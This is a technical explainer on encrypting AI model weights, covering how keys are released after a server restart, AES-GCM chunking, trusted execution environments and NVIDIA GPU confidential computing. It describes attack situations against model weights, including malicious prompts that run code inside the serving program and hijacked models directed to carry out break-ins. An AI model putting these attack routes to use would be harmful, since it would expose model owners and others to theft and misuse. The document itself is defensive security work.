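# Protecting AI model weights with encryption and key release after restart

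## Why encrypted weights need a key after every restart

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, stored on disk in one or more files that can total terabytes. A company can keep the weights private by encrypting these files, which makes them useless to anyone without the key. The weights must be decrypted to run the model, because the processor needs the actual numbers to multiply them by the user's input. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet fast enough for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

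A person or an automated system has to supply the key each time a server starts. A server that gets its key automatically is running again within minutes of a power cut, even if an attacker caused it, whereas one that needs a person to supply the key stays down until someone does.

### Theft and unauthorised use

A thief needs only one readable copy of a model's weights to avoid the cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of its mathematical operations. RAND put the cost of computing power to run the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might work out the architecture from the structure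 of the weights.

Once someone steals the weights, the developer cannot control the copy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that when developers publish a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards, and the developer can see little of what they do. The same would apply to a stolen copy.

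RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and refers to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper in French translation, covers a US member of Congress's request to five AI companies for data on attempted thefts, and reports that few thefts by hostile outsiders are publicly known. The short public record doesn't show that thefts are rare, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

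Unauthorised use is a different harm, in which somebody runs the model without permission while the weights stay where they are. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had closely restricted. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

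Criminals do the same thing in bulk, a practice called "LLMjacking". According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests. One attacker's tool instructed any model it reached to plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps, at the model owner's expense. Underground sellers also resell access to commercial models at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

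The owner of a misused model can still revoke the access or switch the machine off. The owner of stolen weights can do neither. Encryption, on the other hand, helps much less against misuse than against theft, because a running server has already decrypted the weights for its legitimate users. Control over the key matters for misuse mainly at start-up, since a machine that never receives the key has no model to misuse. (Training a rival model on the original's outputs, known as distillation, is different again. It imitates the model's behaviour without touching the weights, and no control over keys prevents it.)

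### One server from power-on to serving

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, distinguishes between protecting data in storage, moving across a network, and in use. During a restart, the weights pass through all three states in a few minutes.

For a single server with AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, the weights are kept in storage, encrypted with a *data key*. This key is symmetric, meaning it both encrypts and decrypts. A copy of the data key is stored next to the weights, but it is encrypted with a second key, the *wrapping key*. The wrapping key is kept elsewhere, in a *key service* (often called a KMS, for key management system), which also controls who may use it. A careful operator keeps wrapping keys in a *hardware security module*, or HSM, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not reveal them.

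When the power comes on, the processor runs the firmware, then the boot loader, then the operating system. If the machine uses *measured boot*, each stage computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes) of the next stage before running it. It records the hash in the *TPM*, a security chip in the server that can also hold secrets tied to those records. Measured boot does not by itself stop an altered boot loader from running, but the recorded hash will be different.

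Next, a loading program starts and fetches the encrypted weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, this program runs in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory should be unreadable even to the host's operating system and administrators. The program holds no secrets of its own at this point, because anyone could extract secrets stored in its code.

The program then requests the key by sending the key service the wrapped data key, a newly made public key and an *attestation*, which is a signed hardware statement of which device and software are running. The key service checks the attestation against its *release policy*, the conditions under which it hands over or uses a key. If the conditions hold, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key and sends it back. Other software on the host may relay the message, but only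 the program in the TEE can decrypt it.

Once the program has the data key, it decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. Some accelerators can receive them over an encrypted connection. If an accelerator can't, the system has to attach it to the TEE by other means, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". The server then begins to answer requests, and readable weights remain somewhere in its hardware for as long as it runs.

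### Where the key can come from

Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a shutdown erases both the decrypted weights and the data key that the program was holding. Only the encrypted file and the wrapped key next to it remain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same problem when they consider running the key service itself inside a TEE. Some TEEs offer no permanent storage, so the service would have to keep its keys in encrypted memory and stay "always up".

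If the data key were saved on the disk, anyone who copied the disk would have both the weights and the key. Encrypting the saved key with another key only moves the problem to that other key, and each further key moves it again. The chain of keys has to end in something that a disk thief does not get, and the few options are a chip in the machine, another machine, or a person.

A chip can supply the key without a network connection. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a system for small devices that derives the decryption key from a hardware key readable only inside the processor's secure area. According to the paper, an adversary can easily obtain the encrypted model, and the protection depends on the key alone. With a TPM, the usual technique is *sealing*, which encrypts a secret so that the chip returns it only when the recorded boot state satisfies a policy.

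Another machine can supply the key over a network, as the key service did above. Its policy might allow it to release the key to any server on the local network, or only to a server that proves it is running an exact version of a specific program. That machine also restarts occasionally and then needs to get its own keys from somewhere.

A person can type in a passphrase, insert a smart card or approve a request on a screen. To avoid depending on one person, an organisation can require a *quorum*, a minimum number of approvers, written k of n. With a quorum of three of five, any three of the five key holders can start the model, but no fewer.

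The most important distinction for security is between *automatic release*, where machines alone decide whether to release the key, and *operator-approved release, where one or more people must act at that restart*. People write every release policy, perhaps months earlier, but the release is still automatic if nobody has to act when the server restarts. The hardware may be identical in both cases. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when the weights need decrypting, "either automatically or manually". The choice matters if an intruder can trigger a restart, because only the manual option requires a person to act before the service connects.

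### RAND's five levels of attacker

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five groups by resources and defines a security level against each, from SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report about research know-how, reproduces the attacker definitions but calls the weight security levels WSL1 to WSL5 instead, though the older names remain clear enough.

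| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and skill but significant access |
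| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question. It is more cautious about SL5, the top level, saying only that one could "plausibly" claim such a system thwarts most of them.

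These are expert judgements, drawn from about thirty interviews. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 involve but disagreed about the highest levels. Some held that the measures for SL3 would already suffice against everyone, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is best read as a rough shared vocabulary. It places disgruntled employees at SL3, alongside crime syndicates, so a system built only to SL2 isn't guaranteed to withstand an attack by the organization's own staff.

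### Eight attack situations

The levels rank attackers by their resources, but for key release, an attacker's starting access matters at least as much. Someone with a stolen disk faces quite different obstacles from someone with the key service's password, even if both have the same budget. The eight situations below differ in what the attacker holds or controls. The examples are invented unless they name a source.

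1. Copied or stolen storage. An intruder downloads the encrypted weights from a cloud storage account, or walks out with a disk that was due for repair. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for an encrypted model file format, assumes exactly this attacker: full access to the file, no access to the keys.

2. Theft of the whole machine while off. Burglars break into a data centre and carry away a complete server. Unlike the disk thief they also have its TPM and anything else on the board, and they can switch the machine on somewhere else, as often as they like.

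3. Altered boot software. During maintenance a technician replaces the boot loader with one that behaves normally, except that it helps to save a copy of the data key when the key arrives. The technician then waits for the next restart.

4. A hostile host administrator. An employee of the cloud provider has full control of the operating system on which the model's program runs, and tries to read the program's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic build their threat model on this case, with the attacker in control of everything outside the TEE.

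5. Physical attack on a running machine. Somebody with access to the rack attaches a probe to the wiring between the processor and its memory while the model is answering requests.

6. A compromised key-service administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example from Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds the key that protects them, and with one edit to the key's policy grants themselves the right to decrypt. No server has to restart at all.

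7. Compromise of the approved program while it runs. A flaw in a software library lets a specially written prompt execute the attacker's code inside the program that holds the decrypted weights. RAND lists code execution triggered by prompts among its routes to weight theft.

8. An approved machine started for an unapproved purpose. One night an employee starts a spare server with the correct hardware and the correct software, and runs the model for an outside client. Every hash matches, and the weights never leave the machine.

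The last situation involves only unauthorised use. The Mythos incident had a similar result, but the model was already running for other people, so the group did not need anyone to release a key. The other seven situations are mostly routes to theft, though several also permit misuse. For instance, the burglars with the stolen server may simply run the model on it without ever extracting the weights.

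The situations also differ in timing. The probe on the memory wiring and the malicious prompt act after the key has arrived, when even the most careful release procedure has already been completed. A release method can still influence how many machines hold readable weights at any moment, and so how many there are to attack. The compromised administrator in the sixth situation can act before the key is released, by changing the release policy itself. *CryptoTensors* leaves that case out and assumes a key service that "can be trusted". This is a reasonable limit for a paper about file formats, but the security of the encrypted file then depends on an assumption that a single stolen administrator account could break.

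## Encrypting weights in storage

*Envelope encryption* is the usual way to combine a data key with a wrapping key. For a model it has four steps:

1. The encrypting program generates a random data key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long.
2. It cuts the weights into chunks and encrypts each one with the data key. It uses *authenticated encryption*, which also produces a short tag for every chunk. Anyone who holds the key can use the tag to check that nobody has changed the chunk.
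3. It sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts it with the wrapping key and returns the wrapped copy.
4. It stores the encrypted chunks, the tags and the wrapped key together, and erases the unwrapped data key from memory.

The second key lets the key service protect terabytes of weights while handling only 32 bytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that because the wrapping key stays inside the service, a thief who wants to read the weights needs permission in the service's policy rather than knowledge of a key.

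The wrapped key also needs protection against tampering, and practice varies. When NIST (2026), the US standards agency, began reviewing its key-wrapping standard in May, it asked which ad hoc combinations of encryption and authentication people were using.

### How AES-GCM encrypts a chunk

A common choice for step 2 is AES-GCM. AES is a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a key, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a way of applying it to longer data. For each message, here one chunk, the program picks a *nonce*, a number that it must never use twice with the same key. AES encrypts the nonce together with a counter, which goes up by one for every 16-byte block. The output is a mask, which the program combines with the weights:

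C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(nonce, counter_i)

P_i is the i-th block of weights, C_i is the encrypted block and K is the data key. The operation ⊕ flips each bit where the mask has a one, so applying the same mask again restores the weights. GCM then computes the tag from the encrypted blocks and a secret value derived from the key. If the tag is wrong at decryption, the program gets an error and no data.

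If a program uses a nonce twice with the same key, it applies the same mask twice. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the mask, leaving C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′, so anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows one of the original chunks can compute the other. Suppose a company encrypts a public model, fine-tunes it, and encrypts the result with the same key and nonces. Anyone who copies both encrypted files can recover the fine-tuned weights, because the original weights are public. The attacker can probably also work out the secret value behind the tags and forge new ones, according to NIST's specification of GCM, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007).

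A power cut can cause this mistake if a server numbers its nonces from a counter in ordinary memory, because the counter starts again from the beginning after a restart. Dworkin therefore requires validated products to prevent repeats after a power loss, for example by regularly saving a counter value that is ahead of the one in use. The danger is to servers that write encrypted weights, such as those saving checkpoints (snapshots of a model during training). Loading a model doesn't create nonces, since it only decrypts.

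### Chunk sizes for a 2 TB model

A model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB (2 × 10¹² bytes). Dworkin limits a single GCM message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes), because a longer message would make the 32-bit counter repeat. Dividing 2 TB by 64 GiB gives 29.1, so the weights must be split into at least 30 chunks.

The other limit is on how many messages the program may encrypt under one key. If it picks its nonces at random, the maximum is 2³², about 4.3 billion. At that limit, the chance that any two 96-bit nonces match is about 2⁻³³, below the specification's maximum of 2⁻³². The table applies both limits to the 2 TB model, assuming a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for each chunk.

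| Chunk size | Chunks | Extra space for nonces and tags | Full encryptions under one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 64 GiB | 30 | 840 bytes | About 143 million |
| 16 MiB | 119,210 | 3.3 MB | About 36,000 |
| 4 KiB | 488,281,250 | 13.7 GB | 8 |

Chunks of about 16 MiB are a good choice. Chunks of 4 KiB would match the units that many disks and file systems use, but a training run that saved the whole model every hour under one key would exceed the limit on the ninth save. With very large chunks, a careful program has to hold up to 64 GiB of unchecked weights while it waits for the tag check, and a single damaged bit means fetching all of them again. Longer messages also make forgery slightly easier, though for a 16 MiB chunk with a 128-bit tag the chance of success per attempt is still only about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

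An operator can also avoid the second limit by using a new data key for every saved version, which restarts the count. Another way is to number the 96-bit nonces in sequence instead of drawing them at random, since Dworkin exempts programs that do this.

The limit matters more to other users of GCM. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called the limit a significant problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with 192-bit nonces and requests comments on whether 2⁶⁴ messages per key would be enough. No draft text existed when this call appeared in June 2026, so the 2007 limits are the ones to design for.

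### Disks, container images and model files

Envelope encryption does not specify which layer of the system encrypts the data. The lowest-level option is whole-disk encryption, which usually uses a mode called AES-XTS. *XTS mode revisited* (Sedláček, 2025) lists BitLocker, VeraCrypt, Cryptsetup and a common type of self-encrypting drive among the systems that use it. XTS encrypts each disk sector in place without changing its length. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), a later part of the same NIST series, explains that this leaves no room for an authentication tag, so XTS does not authenticate the data.

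An attacker who can write to the disk can therefore damage the weights without causing an error. Changing one encrypted block scrambles 16 bytes, or eight weights, into values the attacker cannot choose. The attacker can also put back an older copy of a sector, which will decrypt correctly. Dworkin still rates XTS as more resistant to manipulation than the other approved modes that lack authentication, and NIST reserves it for devices that have no room for authentication tags. Tape drives do have room, and IEEE (2019), an engineering association, has a separate standard for authenticated encryption on such devices, which is useful for backups.

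In September 2026, NIST published a draft revision of its XTS rules, open for comment until October 16, which adopts a 2025 version of the underlying IEEE standard. According to NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026), the draft clarifies the "key scope" limits on how much data one key may cover.

For model weights, though, the main weakness of disk encryption, whatever the cipher, is that once the machine has unlocked the disk, any program with permission to read the file gets unencrypted weights. An ordinary copy to another machine is also unencrypted. Disk encryption therefore protects against a thief who removes a disk on the pretext of repair, but not against an intruder who downloads the file through the running server.

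Encrypting the model itself avoids this, because the file stays encrypted wherever it is copied. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes to do this with container images, the standard packages for cloud software. The model's owner encrypts and signs an image containing the weights. A server can store and move this image like any other, but can decrypt it only inside a TEE, after attestation. The advantage is that existing distribution tools already handle container images. Red Hat presents the work as exploratory and gives no cipher details or measurements, so its speed at 2 TB is unknown.

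*CryptoTensors* mentions other, more specialised tools. Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts weights in chunks for fast loading but has limited key management. Tools from Intel and Microsoft work only with particular model formats.

### Encrypting each tensor separately

*CryptoTensors* proposes an extension of Safetensors, a widely used file format for weights. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix). The raw numbers follow. A program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs, which would be impossible if the owner encrypted the whole file as one piece.

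The extension keeps the header readable and encrypts each tensor with its own random data key, using AES-GCM. A master key (a wrapping key in this report's terms) encrypts the data keys, and the header stores the encrypted keys, nonces and tags. The owner signs the header. Because the tags are in the header, an encrypted tensor is the same length as the original, and existing programs can still find it. Each data key encrypts only one message, so the limit of 2³² messages per key is irrelevant, but a tensor above 64 GiB would have to be split.

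However, the names and shapes in the readable header reveal much of the model's architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say an owner may want to keep secret.

The header also contains release policies. The loading program checks a "local" policy, and the key service checks a "remote" one before it releases the master key. Only the remote check can constrain someone who controls the machine, since that person can run a loading program that skips the local check. The design therefore relies heavily on the key service, which the paper assumes is trustworthy. This service releases the master key, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic's service would release only the data key. A compromised loading program would therefore obtain the master key and could open every file protected by it.

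The paper tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on a server with an ordinary hard disk, and repeated each measurement 20 times. Encryption added about 60% to the time it took to save a model, but only 178 KB to the 32-billion-parameter file, and it left the speed of the running model almost unchanged.

Loading was much slower. With vLLM, a popular program for running language models, the largest model took 112 seconds to load instead of 7.6. At that rate, a 2 TB model would take nearly an hour to load after every restart. The paper's text gives an average slowdown of about eight times, but its measurements range from six to twenty times.

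Decryption would take only a small part of that hour. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, it took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and the program spent nearly all the rest copying data in memory. At that speed, the AES work for 2 TB would take about six minutes on the test machine, and less if several processor cores shared it. The comparison probably also makes unencrypted files look faster to load than they would be after a power cut. Loading 66 GB in 7.6 seconds is far faster than any hard disk can deliver, so the operating system presumably had the file in memory already. After a power cut it would not, and both versions would have to be read from disk.

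*CryptoTensors* also lets owners encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter model made saving it take about 5% longer. The paper suggests that partial encryption can still give strong confidentiality if the owner picks the right tensors, but it measured only time and memory, not how much of the model an attacker could rebuild from the other 90%. Encrypting everything is therefore safer for a valuable model.

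### Swapped chunks and old versions

A valid tag proves that somebody with the key encrypted the chunk, but not where the chunk belongs. If an intruder swaps chunks 5 and 9 along with their nonces and tags, every check still succeeds and the model loads with its weights in the wrong places.

GCM can address this because its tag can also cover extra data that is left unencrypted. Dworkin suggests a sequence number or a timestamp. For weights, sensible extra data would be the model's name and version, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks. The loading program supplies the values it expects, and a chunk that is out of place fails the check. Including the total also lets the program detect a file whose last chunks are missing. The signed header in *CryptoTensors* gives tensors similar protection by tying each name to a particular tag.

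Rollback is harder to detect. In this attack, the intruder replaces the entire file with an older version, including that version's wrapped key, tags and signature. The intruder may want the older model because its safeguards were weaker. Because the old file is authentic, nothing inside it can reveal the switch, so the loading program has to get the current version number from somewhere the intruder can't change. Alternatively, the key service can stop unwrapping keys for retired versions.

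The intruder might also supply an unencrypted file. The loading program in *CryptoTensors* treats any file without an encryption field in its header as ordinary Safetensors. This helps compatibility, but it also lets an intruder avoid the signature check. A server meant to run only encrypted models should reject unencrypted ones.

None of these tricks discloses the weights directly, but they can still help a thief if the loading program accepts older formats such as Python's Pickle, whose files can run arbitrary code when opened. A thief who substitutes a Pickle file could run their own code inside the program that is about to receive the data key.

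### Changing and destroying keys

Replacing keys from time to time, known as *rotation*, takes little work for the wrapping key. The key service unwraps the data key and wraps it again with a new wrapping key, without re-encrypting the 2 TB of weights. Replacing the data key requires reading the whole file, re-encrypting it and writing it again.

Rotating only the wrapping key gives limited protection after a theft, because the data key stays the same. Suppose a thief has copied the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. If the owner rotates the wrapping key and destroys the old one, the stolen wrapped key becomes useless. But if the thief gets back into the storage account, copies the tiny file containing the newly wrapped key, and later gains access to the key service, they can still decrypt the weights they stole the first time. If the owner had changed the data key too, the thief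 would have had to copy all 2 TB again, which takes longer and is easier to notice. Rotating only the wrapping key is reasonable as routine maintenance, but after a suspected theft of ciphertext the owner should change both keys.

An owner can also delete a model by destroying its keys. If no copy of the wrapping key survives, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes unreadable, including those on forgotten backup tapes. This works only if nobody has kept the data key unwrapped or under another wrapping key, and a server that is still running the model will still have readable weights. Giving each version its own wrapping key lets the owner delete one version without losing the others, and makes it impossible to roll back to the deleted version.

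For the same reason, an owner who accidentally loses the only wrapping key loses the model. Owners therefore keep backups of their keys, but they must find and destroy every backup when they want the model gone.

### Readable copies left behind

Encrypting one copy of a model's weights does not protect the others. The weights exist unencrypted long before anyone prepares the model for release. Training servers write checkpoints, engineers convert the weights into other formats, and a researcher may copy a version to a workstation for an experiment. A version compressed to 4 bits per weight would take up 500 GB instead of 2 TB, which would make it easier to steal.

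Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can expose the weights, however well the running system protects them. Their simpler remedy is to secure the training servers as well as possible, encrypt the finished weights, and immediately destroy the unencrypted copies. The stricter remedy is to train and finish the model inside a TEE, so that the weights never exist unencrypted outside it.

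Deleting files reliably is difficult because solid-state drives can keep old data in areas that ordinary software cannot reach. Whole-disk encryption helps here despite its weaknesses. If the training servers encrypted their disks from the start, any data left on a discarded drive is unreadable without the disk key. Disk encryption works well alongside file encryption because it protects stray copies of the weights, while file encryption protects the official copy.

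### Stealing now, decrypting later

An attacker who cannot decrypt stolen weights today can keep them and might later steal the key, or build or rent a quantum computer large enough to break some of today's encryption.

A large enough quantum computer would break public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, but the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key still needs around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is out of reach. The encrypted weights are therefore safe from direct attack, and so is a data key wrapped with AES inside an HSM. The weak point is the message that carries the data key to the loading program, because it is encrypted with the program's public key. An attacker who recorded that message and has the encrypted weights could break the public-key encryption to get the data key, then decrypt the weights.

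The loading program and key service should use a public-key method designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024. The loading program sends an ML-KEM public key with its attestation. The key service uses this public key to produce a fresh secret that only the loading program can recover, then wraps the data key with AES under that secret. Cautious designers combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both.

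How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable. A company's commercial lead may last only a year or two, while a model that is good at finding software flaws could be dangerous for longer. The change also has to come before the theft, because changing keys later can't protect a stolen copy of the weights if the attacker also recorded the old key message that goes with it.

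## Protecting weights in memory while the model runs

Storage encryption no longer protects the weights in memory once the loading program has decrypted them. The server's hardware has to prevent other programs and people from accessing them, often for weeks at a time.

### Why the processor needs readable weights

Running a model is mostly multiplication, which does not work on numbers encrypted with ordinary methods. If a program encrypts 3 and 4 with AES and multiplies the results, decrypting the product gives a meaningless number instead of 12.

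*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers so that decrypting the result gives the correct answer. If this worked for large models, a server could restart and run the model without receiving the data key, although somebody would still need a key to read the answers.

The obstacle is the extra memory and computation these methods need. Each encrypted number takes up far more space than the original. Every multiplication adds random noise, which the server must periodically remove in a slow extra step, and the server must approximate functions other than addition and multiplication. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged these methods too immature for *inference*, the running of a trained model, but gave no measurements.

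### The route from disk to accelerator

Most current designs start with a *confidential virtual machine* (confidential VM), a TEE that contains a complete virtual machine with its own operating system. The central processor (CPU) encrypts the VM's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The hypervisor, the host software that starts and stops virtual machines, can shut the VM down but can't read its memory.

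NVIDIA's GPUs, the most widely used accelerators, depend on this CPU feature for their own protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the CPU must support Intel's version (TDX) or AMD's (SEV). For AMD, they recommend the stronger SEV-SNP, which also protects against tampering with memory.

The table follows the weights through such a system.

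| Where the weights are | Their form | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, network and host memory | Encrypted with the data key | Only someone who also has the data key |
| Confidential VM | Readable to software in the VM, encrypted in the memory chips | The loading program, the VM's operating system, and anyone who takes control of either |
| Link from CPU to GPU | Encrypted with a temporary key | The confidential VM and the GPU |
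| GPU memory | Readable, behind hardware access controls | Code that the confidential VM runs on the GPU, and anyone who gets past the controls |
| Links between GPUs | Encrypted or readable, depending on the GPU | On unencrypted links, anyone who can tap them |
| GPU computing cores | Readable | Code running on the GPU |

The second row covers a lot of software. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access readable weights to be inside the attested boundary, including the program that serves the model, such as vLLM. A monitoring tool installed in the same VM could also expose the weights. Encrypted memory does not protect the weights in the seventh attack situation, where a malicious prompt runs the attacker's code inside the approved program, because the CPU decrypts memory for any code in the VM, including the attacker's.

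The third row needs an extra step on many systems. The CPU prevents the GPU from reading the confidential VM's memory directly, so the VM encrypts the weights again and puts them in a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. Anyone on the host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

Newer hardware can avoid the buffer with two standards, TDISP and IDE. TDISP lets the confidential VM accept the GPU as part of its TEE, and IDE encrypts traffic on the PCIe connection between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU and GPU must both support the standards, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

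### Three designs for including the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three ways of extending protection from the CPU to the accelerator.

In the first, only the accelerator decrypts the weights. It either generates the key itself or gets it from a key service that has checked the accelerator's attestation. The CPU passes along encrypted data it cannot read, so the host software doesn't need a TEE. A hostile host administrator would find no readable weights in the CPU's memory.

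The second design links a TEE on the CPU to one on the accelerator. The CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them over. NVIDIA's confidential VMs use this design, which is also the one shown in the table above. It protects the link, but a flaw in either TEE can expose the model, and the key service has to check both.

The third design attaches an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the CPU. The CPU or hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the TEE, for instance by letting only certain processor cores communicate with it. Alternatively, the whole VM can be the TEE, with the accelerator assigned to it. This design works with older chips, but the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, and say the accelerator still needs its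 own memory protection and a way to turn off debugging.

The first design protects best against the host but is the furthest from commercial use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, calls for something close to it. The task force is a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists on defences against the most capable states. The draft would require accelerators to block the host from sensitive memory on their own, whatever software the host runs. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU.

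The draft's other criticism applies even to an accelerator that controls its own memory. The host still controls which operations the accelerator performs, and a hostile host could combine permitted operations to copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues found no defence against this in current products. They suggest, as possible remedies, either firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or large fixed blocks of code checked in advance. The firmware needs the chip maker's help, while the fixed blocks don't but make the model's software harder to write and change.

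### What Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin encrypt

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs and continued it in Blackwell and Rubin. The three generations differ mainly in their links, particularly NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-to-GPU link | Encrypted through a bounce buffer in the one-GPU mode | Encrypted, directly if the other hardware supports TDISP and IDE | Inside the rack's protected domain |
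| GPU memory | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated, not encrypted | Described by NVIDIA as protected, with no mention of memory encryption |
| NVLink | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted on HGX B200 and B300 systems, for up to eight GPUs | Inside the rack's protected domain |

Hopper's first confidential mode gave each confidential VM a single GPU, according to NVIDIA's release notes. This was too small for the largest models. A later mode, Protected PCIe, lets one VM use eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but according to NVIDIA's summary of the release, it drops NVLink encryption to improve performance. Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. An owner worried about someone tapping the links between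 GPUs therefore has a good reason to prefer Blackwell.

Rubin widens the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover the InfiniBand or Ethernet networks between racks, and that a single server without this protection breaks it for the whole system. A model spread over several racks needs separate network encryption.

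Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts weights in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory beside its processor. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, claims that Nvidia's GPUs since Hopper have had "hardware encryption circuits integrated into the HBM memory subsystem". Jain and colleagues write that the weights are in HBM as plain data, and that the GPU only controls who may read them. Red Hat also describes the GPU decrypting the weights into a region of memory, with hardware firewalls that block access by the CPU and neighbouring GPUs.

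NVIDIA's product page says that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", which a reader could easily take to mean that data in the memory chips is encrypted. The *Architecture Summary* states more precisely that the weights are readable inside protected CPU and GPU memory and never exposed to the host as plaintext. For Hopper and Blackwell, the evidence better supports the view that GPU memory is isolated but not encrypted, and an owner should plan on that basis.

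Speed is the likely reason. A GPU reads the weights from memory repeatedly, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, lists memory speeds of about 8 TB per second for a Blackwell GB300 GPU and 22 TB per second for Rubin. The CPU in the *CryptoTensors* tests decrypted about 5.7 GB per second, so a GB300 would have to decrypt roughly 1,400 times faster to keep up with its memory. Dedicated circuits are much faster than software, but Jain and colleagues call the cost prohibitive.

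### What the protection costs in speed

The most detailed recent figures come from NVIDIA, the GPU manufacturer. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares the same server with and without confidential computing. The server was an HGX B300 with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel TDX, running the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B on the SGLang serving program.

With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, protection reduced throughput by 2.0% at 4 simultaneous requests and by 7.5% at 128. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it reduced throughput by 1.0% to 3.6%. The headline claim of "98% of performance" is therefore near the favourable end of the range. At the largest loss, 7.5%, an operator would need about 8% more GPUs to serve the same number of users.

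NVIDIA attributes the loss to two causes. Each piece of work the CPU gives the GPU adds a fixed security overhead, so many small pieces add more overhead than a few large ones. Encryption also slows transfers between the two chips. NVIDIA changed the serving software to reduce both effects, so an operator with older software may lose more performance. NVIDIA lists the waiting time before the first token among its measurements, but the post doesn't include it in the results.

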